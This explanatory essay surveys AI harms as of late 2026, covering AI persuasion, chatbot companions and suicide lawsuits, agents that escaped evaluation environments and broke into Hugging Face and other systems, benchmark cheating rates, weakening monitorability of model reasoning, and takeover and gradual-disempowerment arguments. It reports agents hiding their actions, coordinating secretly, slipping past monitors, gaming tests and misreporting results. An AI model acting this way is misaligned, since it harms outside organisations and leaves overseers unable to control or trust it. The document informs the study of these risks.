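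Nobody has a reliable total for the damage from AI-aided attacks. Victims often don't disclose attacks, and investigators may not be able to tell whether the attacker used a model. Mengesha and colleagues could not estimate even a trend for attacks on banks.

### Persuasion

A language model can try to change people's minds in conversation. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence than changed survey answers because donating costs money.

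Persuading people without their noticing seems to be much harder than persuading them openly. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, November 2026) describes an experiment with 3,160 people in which a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, opinion had moved by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

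The smaller effect could still matter more in total. If one voter in 100 agreed to the open conversation, average opinion would move by about 0.2 points. A company that secretly adjusted a chatbot used by every voter might move it by 1 point. However, the company would have to hide the change from its own staff and from outsiders who test its models. Politics may also come up less often in ordinary use than it did in the experiment.

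Persuasion isn't always harmful. In 2024 Thomas Costello and colleagues had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a chatbot that argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. The harm depends on whether the arguments are true. When Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in 2025, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

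### Companions and mental health

Many young people talk to chatbots about their private lives. Gallup surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and 404 Media's *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (November 2026) reports that 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice. Those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so few can be relying on chatbots alone.

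The survey can't show whether chatbots make people lonely or lonely people turn to chatbots. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI tried to find out in 2025 by asking 981 adults to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks, with the type of conversation assigned at random. The heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. But the participants chose how long to use it, so this result has the same weakness as the survey.

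*Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers' tests miss much of this kind of harm. A test normally checks whether a single reply is acceptable. But someone may gradually stop seeing friends because a chatbot is always patient and never needs anything back, even if every reply over those months was acceptable. Feeds can also do harm gradually, but unlike a feed, a chatbot replies to what the user has just confided.

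The most serious allegations involve suicide. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son killed himself. He had spent months talking to one of the company's companion chatbots. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case go ahead and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's words as protected speech. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle this case and several similar ones.

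In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI. They allege that ChatGPT discouraged him from confiding in them and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. As with the social media cases, neither a lawsuit nor a settlement proves what caused a death. But a chatbot company may find it harder than a social media company to blame other people's posts, because its own model generated the replies.

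OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. Most of them would presumably have had such thoughts without ChatGPT, and a good reply might save a life. Mengesha and colleagues' estimates suggest that replies improved during 2025, although many were still bad.

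### Agents that got out of their tests

Until 2026, loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can't readily stop it, was mostly confined to theory and laboratory demonstrations. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a closed environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The test measured hacking skill, and the models broke in to look for the answers. They included GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public, and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI had reduced the models' tendency to refuse hacking tasks to measure their full ability.

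The models obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's database and used a few accounts on other services without permission. ABC7 San Francisco's *What are the top threats posed by AI* (2026) cites investigations by METR and Redwood Research, which found that about 700 agents took part and tried to hide what they had done. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the agents had already swapped notes on cheating through a hidden message board in May and June, and that OpenAI's staff didn't notice for weeks. Staff eventually spotted an escape and cleaned up the system, but the agents got out again two days later without anyone noticing.

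Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it, partly by using AI models. Guardrails on commercial models hindered this work, so analysts switched to a Chinese model, according to iTnews' *OpenAI models running benchmark breached AI platform Hugging Face*. Willison considers this the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software less secure. Developers restrict help with hacking to stop criminals, but a company under attack may urgently need the same help.

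After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six in which Claude models entered the systems of three outside organisations. The models had been told that the exercise was a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's real data. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the time of the report had noticed the intrusion.

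The three models involved behaved differently when signs appeared that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7, the oldest, identified the system as real in its written reasoning and continued. Claude Mythos 5 considered that its target might be real, then went back to concluding that everything was simulated. An unreleased research model stopped. Anthropic thinks this fits a pattern in which better models behave better, but three incidents are far too few to establish one.

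Both companies slowed down for a time. OpenAI shut down the prototype and locked it away, tightened its controls, and brought in METR and Redwood Research. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests the day it found the first signs of trouble, and later paused training of unreleased models for several weeks, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

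OpenAI paused again in late September, this time because a research model had gained limited internet access, and resumed on 1 October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes the rules that followed. Frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

News of that pause came hours after the disclosure that OpenAI's agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In one case they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, a group that evaluates AI, thinks that agents also tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site, but OpenAI has not confirmed this.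 The agents don't appear to have exposed any private data.

Anthropic considers its own incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values, because the models had false information about where they were and did what the exercise asked. It found no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The incidents occurred in only six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. Anthropic's usual safeguards, which it had left off for the tests, would have blocked the behaviour.

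That defence works less well for OpenAI, whose models had to break through a barrier to reach the internet and kept trying for the sake of a test score. The defence also doesn't cover the agents on government websites, which were gathering information, a task much closer to what ordinary users ask for. An agent that treats every limit as an obstacle to its task can do harm without having a sinister goal. Krystal Jackson of the Institute for Security and Technology told ABC7 San Francisco that vague instructions might next time lead a swarm of agents to attack hospitals.

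### Cheating and oversight

These agents were trying to cheat on a test, and milder forms of cheating are common. A coding agent might delete a test that its program keeps failing, then report that every test passed. Reinforcement learning can make this more likely when the checking program doesn't detect the cheating.

In early December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates across 25 scenarios in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. The last column of the table is calculated from those rates, assuming that each run is independent.

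| Model | Share of runs with cheating | Chance of cheating at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | over 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | over 99% |

Google made both the third-best of these models and the worst, so how often a model cheats doesn't depend only on which company built it. The best model's low rate suggests that developers can train away most cheating, or at least most of what these scenarios detect. Even so, if given ten such tasks a day, that model would cheat about once every twelve days. Rates in everyday work may be quite different.

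Developers catch much of this by reading the reasoning that models write out before they act. Anthropic only knew that Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real because the model had written it down. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, found that this method is getting weaker. Models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, and they can better control what their reasoning shows when asked. When the institute told models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions.

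The models in those tests were following instructions, so the results show what they can do rather than what they tend to do. But a company has to observe its models to learn their tendencies, and the institute concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace reading their reasoning. If a model can also tell when it is being tested, its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it will behave in real use.

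### How large is the harm so far?

Most of the measured harm from language models is modest. The escaped agents killed nobody, and their known damage is stolen credentials, some exposed data and a lot of work for security staff. The covert chatbot barely changed anyone's politics. Carlini recalls that in 2019 OpenAI worried publicly about GPT-2, an early language model that went on to do no damage. He adds that he had dismissed those worries for a bad reason, because GPT-2 was harmless only because it was not very capable.

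Nobody has publicly traced a mass-casualty event to a language model. Some people have used chatbots before committing violence, including the man who blew up a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, injuring seven people. He might well have found the same information through a search engine. The Minab school strike killed far more people than any other event this year in which AI may have had a part, but the public evidence points mainly to an outdated military record.

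Suicides are probably the largest direct loss of life from language models. If each death loses 40 healthy years, chatbots would have to cause 2,500 deaths a year to match the harm from the hypothetical System A. The known lawsuits allege far fewer, but they include only deaths that a family connected with a chatbot. Nobody has counted the people whom a chatbot talked out of suicide.

Language models have also reached fewer people than feeds have, and for less time. More than a billion people use them, while Facebook alone has around three billion users. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Aaron Chatterji and colleagues, put ChatGPT's traffic at about 2.5 billion messages a day in mid-2025. At one minute per message, that is 42 million hours, less than 2% of the 2.4 billion hours that Vendrov and Nixon estimated for Facebook, YouTube and Netflix. Use has grown since then, but it would have to reach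 more than fifty times its mid-2025 level to match them.

Hours of attention are a poor measure of an agent's effects, however, because an agent can work all night without anyone watching. It may also harm people who have never used it. Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's review, for example, had no part in the tests that led agents into their systems.

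## Which kind of AI is most likely to cause an extreme catastrophe?

An extreme or existential catastrophe usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. No AI system has come close to causing either. People could cause such a catastrophe with AI's help, for example through an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war that escalates too fast to stop. Another worry, specific to AI, is that systems might take control by their own actions.

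### What a takeover would require

To take control from people and keep it, a system would probably need broad knowledge of the world, because it would have to deal with computers, money and human opponents. It would have to plan over months or years, act outside its original task, gain resources such as computing power, and keep running when people tried to switch it off. It would also need goals that conflict with human interests, since otherwise it would have no reason to take control.

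AlphaZero, a program that Google DeepMind announced in 2017, shows why great skill in a narrow field isn't enough to cause an extreme catastrophe. It learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, and soon beat the best specialised programs. It plans by searching many moves ahead, but it considers only legal moves in the game. More skill at chess wouldn't help it stop someone from unplugging its computer, because its model of the game doesn't include the computer or the people around it.

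| Kind of system | Broad knowledge | Long-range planning | Can act widely and gain resources | Hard to switch off | Goals that could conflict with ours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | No | Only in a game | No | No | Only in a game |
| Recommender systems | No | Little | No | Only commercially | Yes, such as engagement |
| Scoring systems | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the target is badly chosen |
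| Control systems | No | Little | Only through their own machine | Sometimes | Yes, such as high prices |
| Autonomous weapons | No | Little | Force, but no resources | Possibly, after launch | Yes, if they pick wrong targets |
| Biological design tools | Only biology | No | No | Only if the weights are public | Hardly |
| Image and video generators | Only appearances | No | No | Only if the weights are public | Hardly |
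| Language-model agents | Yes | Partly | Yes, through computers and people | If copies escape | Possibly |

Only the agents have at least a partial entry in every column. An agent could still use the narrower systems to make a takeover worse, since an agent that can write code can also learn to run a design tool or a drone.

### Baum's analysis of 2024 models

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, made a more careful comparison of this sort. Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, listed seven characteristics that earlier theorists thought a takeover might require, and checked them against published evidence about models such as GPT-4. Six are abilities (C1 to C6) and the seventh is dangerous goals (C7). He related them with a simple formula:

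R = P_T(C1, …, C6) × P_K(C7)

R is the risk of a takeover catastrophe. P_T is the probability that a system could take over, and P_K is the probability that it would do so, with catastrophic results, if it could. If P_T were 1% and P_K were 10%, the risk would be 0.1%. Baum gave no numbers himself because he thought the theory too uncertain. He took the six abilities from Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* and warned that a takeover might not need all of them, or might need others.

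The largest gap he found was in strategy. Researchers had asked GPT-4 for a sentence that would still make sense with its words in reverse order, and it gave "We need both to survive", which becomes "Survive to both need we". The evidence on goals was mixed. A model trained to predict text might in theory seize the world's computers to predict it better. A model that had learned only patterns of text would never form such a plan, but it would also lack the knowledge to take over.

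Baum concluded that existing models had a low, perhaps very low, probability of being able to take over. He didn't rule it out, partly because models might have undiscovered abilities or be concealing some. He saw no case yet for extreme measures such as a worldwide ban backed by military force, but wanted governments to watch for growth in the six abilities.

His findings are now history, and the last column of the table shows how models have changed.

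| Characteristic | Baum's finding in 2024 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Improving its own intelligence | Only in areas such as coding exercises | Partly met: AI does much of the work of building AI, but people direct it |
| Strategy | Poor at basic planning | Partly met: agents complete long tasks, but not reliably |
| Social manipulation | Some skill, mostly in games and anecdotes | Met for persuasion in conversation |
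| Hacking | A useful tool for human hackers | Met: agents have broken into companies' systems on their own |
| Technology research | Helps human scientists | Partly met: AI makes discoveries, but building things still takes people |
| Economic productivity | Promising, but developers were losing money | Partly met: AI writes most of the code at many companies, but people still run them |
| Dangerous goals | Unclear | Not shown: agents break rules to finish tasks, but none is known to have sought control for its own sake |

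The change in hacking is the most striking. In 2024 Baum thought the real concern would be a model that hacked by itself, for instance to escape limits on its behaviour. OpenAI's agents hacked by themselves in July 2026, though only to get the answers to a test. Baum also wrote that it would be a much bigger concern than anything he had found if language models did most of the leading research on language models. That hasn't quite happened. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, points out that the highest level of automation in Anthropic's chart of its own AI development is still at 0%.

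By Baum's standard, several warning signs have appeared, and he suggested that such signs could justify halting development until the danger is resolved. But they don't show that a takeover is near. An AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its electricity and its supply of new chips, because people still run the power stations and chip factories. A system could avoid this problem by gaining influence first and waiting until people had built enough robots to replace themselves, but it would have to go undetected for years.

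### Would the danger come from another design?

The argument about takeover became very public in September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). In response to similar warnings from Anthropic staff, Newport (2026) argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough.

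Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that would learn as the brain does, thinks language models will never reach superintelligence. He still fears a catastrophe because he expects another design to reach it suddenly. Humans invented farming, science and rockets without outside help, using brains all built to one plan. That plan fits into a fairly small genome, so Byrnes infers that the brain's learning method must be simple enough for someone to discover. Language models get most of their power from imitating human writing, which he thinks makes it hard for them to go far beyond what people already know.

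Byrnes guesses that an AI using the brain's method could train on a single gaming graphics card. Once such an AI did anything impressive, he thinks researchers would need at most 30 person-years of work, and at most about two years, to make it superintelligent. Tens of thousands of groups could then build one, and rules for giant data centres would barely slow them down. He expects this design to arrive in perhaps 5 to 25 years, though he wouldn't be surprised if it came earlier or later.

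The hardware estimate looks optimistic. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections, and storing just one byte for each would take 100,000 gigabytes, about 3,000 times the memory of a top gaming card. Byrnes could be right that a good design needs far less memory, but nobody has built one. Neuroscientists have studied the brain for decades without finding the simple method he expects.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has a related objection to language models. He thinks they lack a good world model, an internal picture of how actions lead to consequences. His start-up is building systems that learn one from video and from taking actions. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* (2026) reviews the evidence, which is mixed. A small language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello formed an internal picture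 of the board. But models trained on driving directions in New York had an internal map full of impossible routes, even though their predictions were nearly flawless. World models aren't ready to replace language models. The head of one company that makes them compares today's versions to the early language model GPT-2.

Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, raises a third objection, that language models can only recombine what they have stored. To demonstrate its alternative to language models, his company presented a strong, light material structured like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's reporters then asked Claude Opus 4.8 for a design and got something similar.

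Recent results in mathematics are strong evidence that AI can invent. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the problem for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction. Training by reward can evidently take models beyond imitation. The proof is weaker evidence about world models, because feedback from the outside world is often less clear than feedback from a proof checker.

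In June 2026 Byrnes said he regretted having written that language models would "plateau". He noted that chess programs improve every year but will never take over the world, and that language models might likewise keep improving at some things while always lacking others. That may be true, but it makes his view harder to test, because no amount of success in mathematics would count against it. A better test is his example of an AI founding a company and growing it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help, which no AI is known to have done.

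If another design does overtake language models, it may be harder to make safe. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist interviewed by Transformer, thinks language models pick up roughly normal human values from the text they learn from. A system trained only by reward has no such starting point. In one early OpenAI experiment, a program in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Language models are becoming more like such systems as developers do more of their training by reward. The agents that broke into a company for test answers were, like the boat program, pursuing a high score instead of doing the intended task.

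### Catastrophe without one powerful system

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive risks, such as a sudden AI takeover, from accumulative risks. In an accumulative risk, many smaller harms from AI weaken a society until it collapses after a shock it would once have survived. These harms might include manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance and the loss of trust in what people see and hear.

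Several kinds of AI harm can together add much more risk than the sum of what each would add alone. Suppose a severe shock has a 10% chance of occurring in a decade and a 1% chance of causing permanent collapse if it does, for an overall risk of 0.1%. If one kind of AI harm doubles the chance of collapse after a shock, the overall risk rises to 0.2%. If five kinds each double it, the chance of collapse after a shock rises to 32% and the overall risk to 3.2%. A researcher who studied each harm separately would find that each adds only 0.1 percentage points.

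Almost every kind of AI could contribute to a catastrophe in which separate harms reinforce each other until society permanently collapses. Feeds and video generators can damage trust, scoring systems make surveillance cheaper, and agents can find weaknesses in the control systems that run power and water. The argument's weak point is that nobody has measured whether these harms reinforce each other strongly enough to cause such a collapse. Societies have also recovered from plagues and world wars, so it would take a great deal of damage to make a collapse permanent.

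In 2025, Jan Kulveit and five colleagues described another slow route, called gradual disempowerment. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have to take some account of what people want. If AI does the work and fights the wars, and taxes on its output fund the state, they no longer have to. Competition makes it hard for any company or country to hold back. People could lose their influence even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

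Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty note in *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work* (2025) that people would lose both the direct control they have through votes and purchases and the indirect influence they have by taking part in society. They cite a study in which job posts for writing and coding fell by 21% after ChatGPT appeared, and posts for creating images fell by 17% after image generators appeared. This is evidence that AI replaces some paid work, which is still far from people losing power.

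Language-model agents contribute most to this risk because they can replace so many kinds of worker. Autonomous weapons would matter too, since a ruler who doesn't need soldiers has less reason to fear a mutiny. Baum outlined a similar path, in which an economy becomes so automated that removing the automation would cause great suffering. Voters could prevent this by insisting on a share of the gains and keeping people involved in important decisions, but they would have to act while they still had the power to do so.

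A social media recommender can only rank items, and no ranking gives it control of a power station. A participant in the online debate over Vendrov and Nixon's essay nevertheless claimed that social media algorithms are an existential risk. One argument was that a system's capability can't be inferred from its goal, so a feed could be dangerous even though its goal is only to keep people watching. That possibility isn't evidence that any feed is powerful. Another argument was that companies had spent more money and computing power on recommender systems than on GPT-3, then the leading language model, but that comparison is years out of date.

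The same person argued more convincingly that feeds could make other catastrophes more likely by drawing attention away from them. If a deadly pandemic began while everyone was following a political scandal, the response might come too late. That makes feeds part of the accumulative route. How much they add to the risk is unclear, because experiments so far have found modest effects on what people believe and haven't tested how people respond to an emergency.

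### AI as normal technology

The best-known sceptical position is that all these scenarios put too much weight on what AI can do. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare all kinds of AI, not only language models, to electricity and the internet. They expect AI to transform society, but over decades and under human control.

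Narayanan and Kapoor base their argument on the gap between what AI can do in the laboratory and how it affects society. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, from September 2025, describes four stages: developers create an ability, companies turn it into a product, users learn to work with it, and institutions change their rules and habits. Risks arise when people deploy AI, so society has many chances to intervene however fast AI's abilities grow. Many limits on a system also lie outside it, so a model can't remove them just by improving its own design. They therefore think people can control AI without first giving it the right goals, and that controlling it this way isn't particularly hard.

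On this view, a mediocre program in charge of a power grid could be more dangerous than a brilliant one in a sealed laboratory. The events of July 2026 challenge this view, because OpenAI's agents did harm during testing, before anyone had deployed the more capable model. But OpenAI's remedy was the kind Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. It cut off internet access and added a faster way to stop its models, without having to solve the problem of their goals.

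Other critics think the essay misjudges speed. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says people use slow adoption to excuse the models' missing abilities. He borrows Byrnes's point that skilled immigrants join an economy quickly, and that an AI that could do what people do would fit in just as fast. A forum post, *is ai as normal technology a misnomer*, objects to the word "normal". Narayanan has described a future in which chief executives could leave most of their big decisions to AI, which few people would call normal.

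Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They said AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams of them, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction has only narrowly held. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI systems, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. As for persuasion, AI now raises far more in donations than professional canvassers do, but giving to charity isn't clearly against the donor's interests.

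Their position on AI that improves itself has changed. In the 2025 guide, they said their framework would hold even if AI could improve itself, because outside limits would remain. Narayanan (2026) said in a July conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds unless there is a break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. He has since written that a fully closed loop of this kind could upset the balance that keeps people in control, and that it would be a better target for regulation than the amount of computing power a developer uses.

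This brings him somewhat closer to his opponents. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, breaks their view into three claims: AI will soon automate AI research, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world almost at once. Each claim concerns both the direction of change and its speed. Someone who expects the same changes over 50 years can reasonably worry less, since governments would have time to notice and correct mistakes.

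### Surveys and forecasts

AI researchers give an extreme catastrophe a low but far from negligible probability. In a large survey by the research group AI Impacts in late 2023, respondents gave a median 5% chance that advances in AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents estimated the chance of this happening specifically because people couldn't control AI, and their median was 10%. The narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one, so the answers clearly depend a lot on the wording.

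Forecasters with good track records have been less worried than AI specialists. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, compared with 3% among the specialists. But these forecasters also gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it reached that standard in July 2025. This suggests they underestimated how quickly AI would improve, though one miss doesn't discredit their forecast for 2100.

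In a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of the experts who responded thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce human-level AI. The survey predates the mathematical results of 2026. More recently, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, saw about a 50% chance that the field still needs one or two big ideas, according to Transformer. None of these surveys asked people to divide the risk of catastrophe among kinds of AI, so a respondent who answered 5% may have been thinking of language models or of systems that nobody has built yet.

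## Do language models get more attention than other systems, and why?

Arguments about extreme catastrophe mostly concern language models, but that doesn't prove language models get more attention than other kinds of AI overall. Nobody keeps a single measure of attention. Research papers, official reports, grants, news stories and polls each give part of the answer, and most of the results depend on how the person counting defines "AI" or "safety".

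### Research papers

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by title and abstract. The number of papers on AI safety rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5% of accepted papers) to 160 in 2023 and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). That was slightly more than the 1,213 papers in 2025 on AI ethics, which deals with problems such as discrimination and loss of privacy and had 318 papers in 2020.

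These figures depend heavily on how Silva and Oduro defined safety research. They counted a paper only if it was about making highly capable systems do what people intend, understanding how those systems work, or preventing misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. They chose this narrow definition because the leading AI companies use it in their own safety rules. Under it, work on making a narrow vision model more robust went into a separate class for reliability, while similar work on a language model counted as safety. The study therefore shows very fast growth in research on the risks of the most capable models, but it doesn't measure how much research goes into making cars or feeds safer.

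*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) defines safety more broadly than Silva and Oduro do. It found nearly as many safety papers as ethics papers (2,874 and 2,959) at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Silva and Oduro looked up 1,882 of those safety papers and put only 27% in their own safety class, and 63% under reliability or general machine learning.

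The ethics papers also cover language models, since they include most work on social bias in those models. Of the 4,226 ethics papers, 883 are in the group closest to scoring systems, which is about whether AI distributes things like loans and jobs fairly. Only 27 are about surveillance and policing.

Safety research has moved towards language models. In 2020, when there were few safety papers, more than half were about understanding how models work. By 2025, about 60% were about attacking models, defending them or restricting what they do. Silva and Oduro link this change to the spread of chatbots.

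| | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract mentions harm to people or social groups | 11% | 78% |
| Uses automated measurements | 94% | 69% |
| Includes a study of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Draws on systems in real use | 0.8% | 4.8% |

The gap in the first row exists partly because Silva and Oduro define ethics research as research on harm to people. They also didn't count catastrophic risk on its own as a mention of such harm, so a paper on preventing an engineered pandemic could fall outside the 11%. The gaps in the last two rows are harder to attribute to definitions. Safety researchers mostly measure models and rarely study what happens to the people who use them.

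Safety papers also rarely focus on catastrophes. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers were mainly about biological risk, controlling hostile models, detecting scheming or testing for dangerous abilities. The true share is probably higher, because Silva and Oduro left out workshops, preprints and company reports, where AI companies publish much of their work on these subjects.

An earlier review by Bálint Gyevnar and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), also found little about extinction. It covered 383 peer-reviewed papers published up to November 2023. About two thirds proposed or tested practical fixes (Kasirzadeh, *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, 2025), and many dealt with ordinary engineering faults or cybersecurity. The review ends just before the rapid growth that Silva and Oduro measured, so it is a poor guide to the field now, but it shows that AI safety research was much broader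 than its reputation. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) notes that people often define the field as mainly about catastrophic harm from future systems.

Much research on language models also leaves their harms unexamined. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI (models that produce text, images and other content) from five leading companies and six American universities. Only 4% of the company papers and 6% of the university papers dealt with high-stakes subjects such as medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. None dealt with addiction to chatbots or relationships with them, although Character.AI already faced lawsuits over both. The companies published less than half as many papers as the universities but received about 50% more citations, so their choice of topics probably has more influence. Strauss and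 colleagues selected papers using terms such as "language model", so their study can't show whether researchers neglect feeds or scores.

### Official bodies and funders

Governments have also focused on general-purpose AI in their largest joint assessments. The first *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), to which 96 experts contributed, covered only general-purpose AI because it had advanced "particularly rapidly" and its risks were "less studied and understood". Neither reason implies that general-purpose AI does the most harm, and the second is getting weaker as researchers publish more safety papers.

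Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition further, to risks that arise at the frontier of what AI can do. They dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the first edition had covered. They wanted to complement other assessments of these wider concerns, including one by a new UN scientific panel. But the panel's first report, the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), is also mainly about general-purpose AI. It discusses human rights, children and the environment, but gives single-task systems much less space than general-purpose ones.

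National AI institutes have made similar choices. Britain created its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test leading models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The United States renamed its equivalent that June, and it concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. But public bodies without "AI" in their names also work on AI. For example, NHTSA investigates driverless cars, and Ofcom supervises social media.

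Leading companies' safety frameworks, which state when a model needs extra safeguards, address mostly the same risks as the institutes do. Silva and Oduro found that the frameworks centre on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. NVIDIA's and Cohere's are exceptions because they also cover discrimination.

Funding is harder to compare because funders rarely sort their grants by kind of system. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research, much of it on language models. In 2023 ten American foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, promised more than $200 million for AI work in the public interest, such as protecting workers and democracy. These sums cover different periods and purposes, so they can't be used to tell which problem gets more money, but they show that work on present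 harms has wealthy backers too.

### News and polls

Companies strongly influenced AI news well before ChatGPT. J. Scott Brennen and colleagues at Oxford studied 760 British articles from the first eight months of 2018 and found that nearly 60% were about industry products, announcements or initiatives. Lu Xian and colleagues later collected 24,827 articles on generative AI from around the world, published between January 2018 and November 2023. Coverage rose sharply around major AI releases and policy debates, and the tone was mostly neutral or positive. Jasper Roe and Mike Perkins found more alarm in British headlines from 2023.

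None of these studies compared chatbots with other kinds of AI, and searching for "AI" would be a bad way to do it because the term's meaning keeps changing. The UN panel calls AI "a moving target", a term applied in turn to symbolic programs, machine learning, generative models and agents. Carlini uses it to mean language models, and many reporters now do roughly the same. They usually call a social media feed "the algorithm", and they covered Meta's $17 billion settlement as a story about social media. Feeds may well have had as much bad press as chatbots over the past decade, but under another name. This change in vocabulary explains some of the apparent dominance of language models. It also causes real neglect of other systems if officials asked to look into "AI" think only of chatbots.

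Polls suggest that ChatGPT changed how people feel about AI in general. The Pew Research Center regularly asks Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38% were more concerned than excited. The figure reached 52% in August 2023 and was still 50% in 2025. The question doesn't mention chatbots, so the rise can't all be attributed to them, but no other kind of AI changed nearly as much in the eight months when concern rose.

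### Why language models stand out

One cause is that people know when they are using a chatbot. The United Nations panel notes that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. Feeds reach even more people, but many don't think of a feed as AI. In a Gallup survey published in January 2025, 99% of Americans had in the past week used at least one of six common products with AI features, including social media, streaming and online shopping. Nearly two thirds did not realise they had used AI.

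Scoring systems are even less visible. A 2022 article, *AI-deploying organizations are key to addressing ‘perfect storm’ of AI risks*, listed the invisibility of AI systems and low public awareness among five conditions that make harm more likely. Low visibility therefore reduces attention to a system and also makes it easier for harm to continue.

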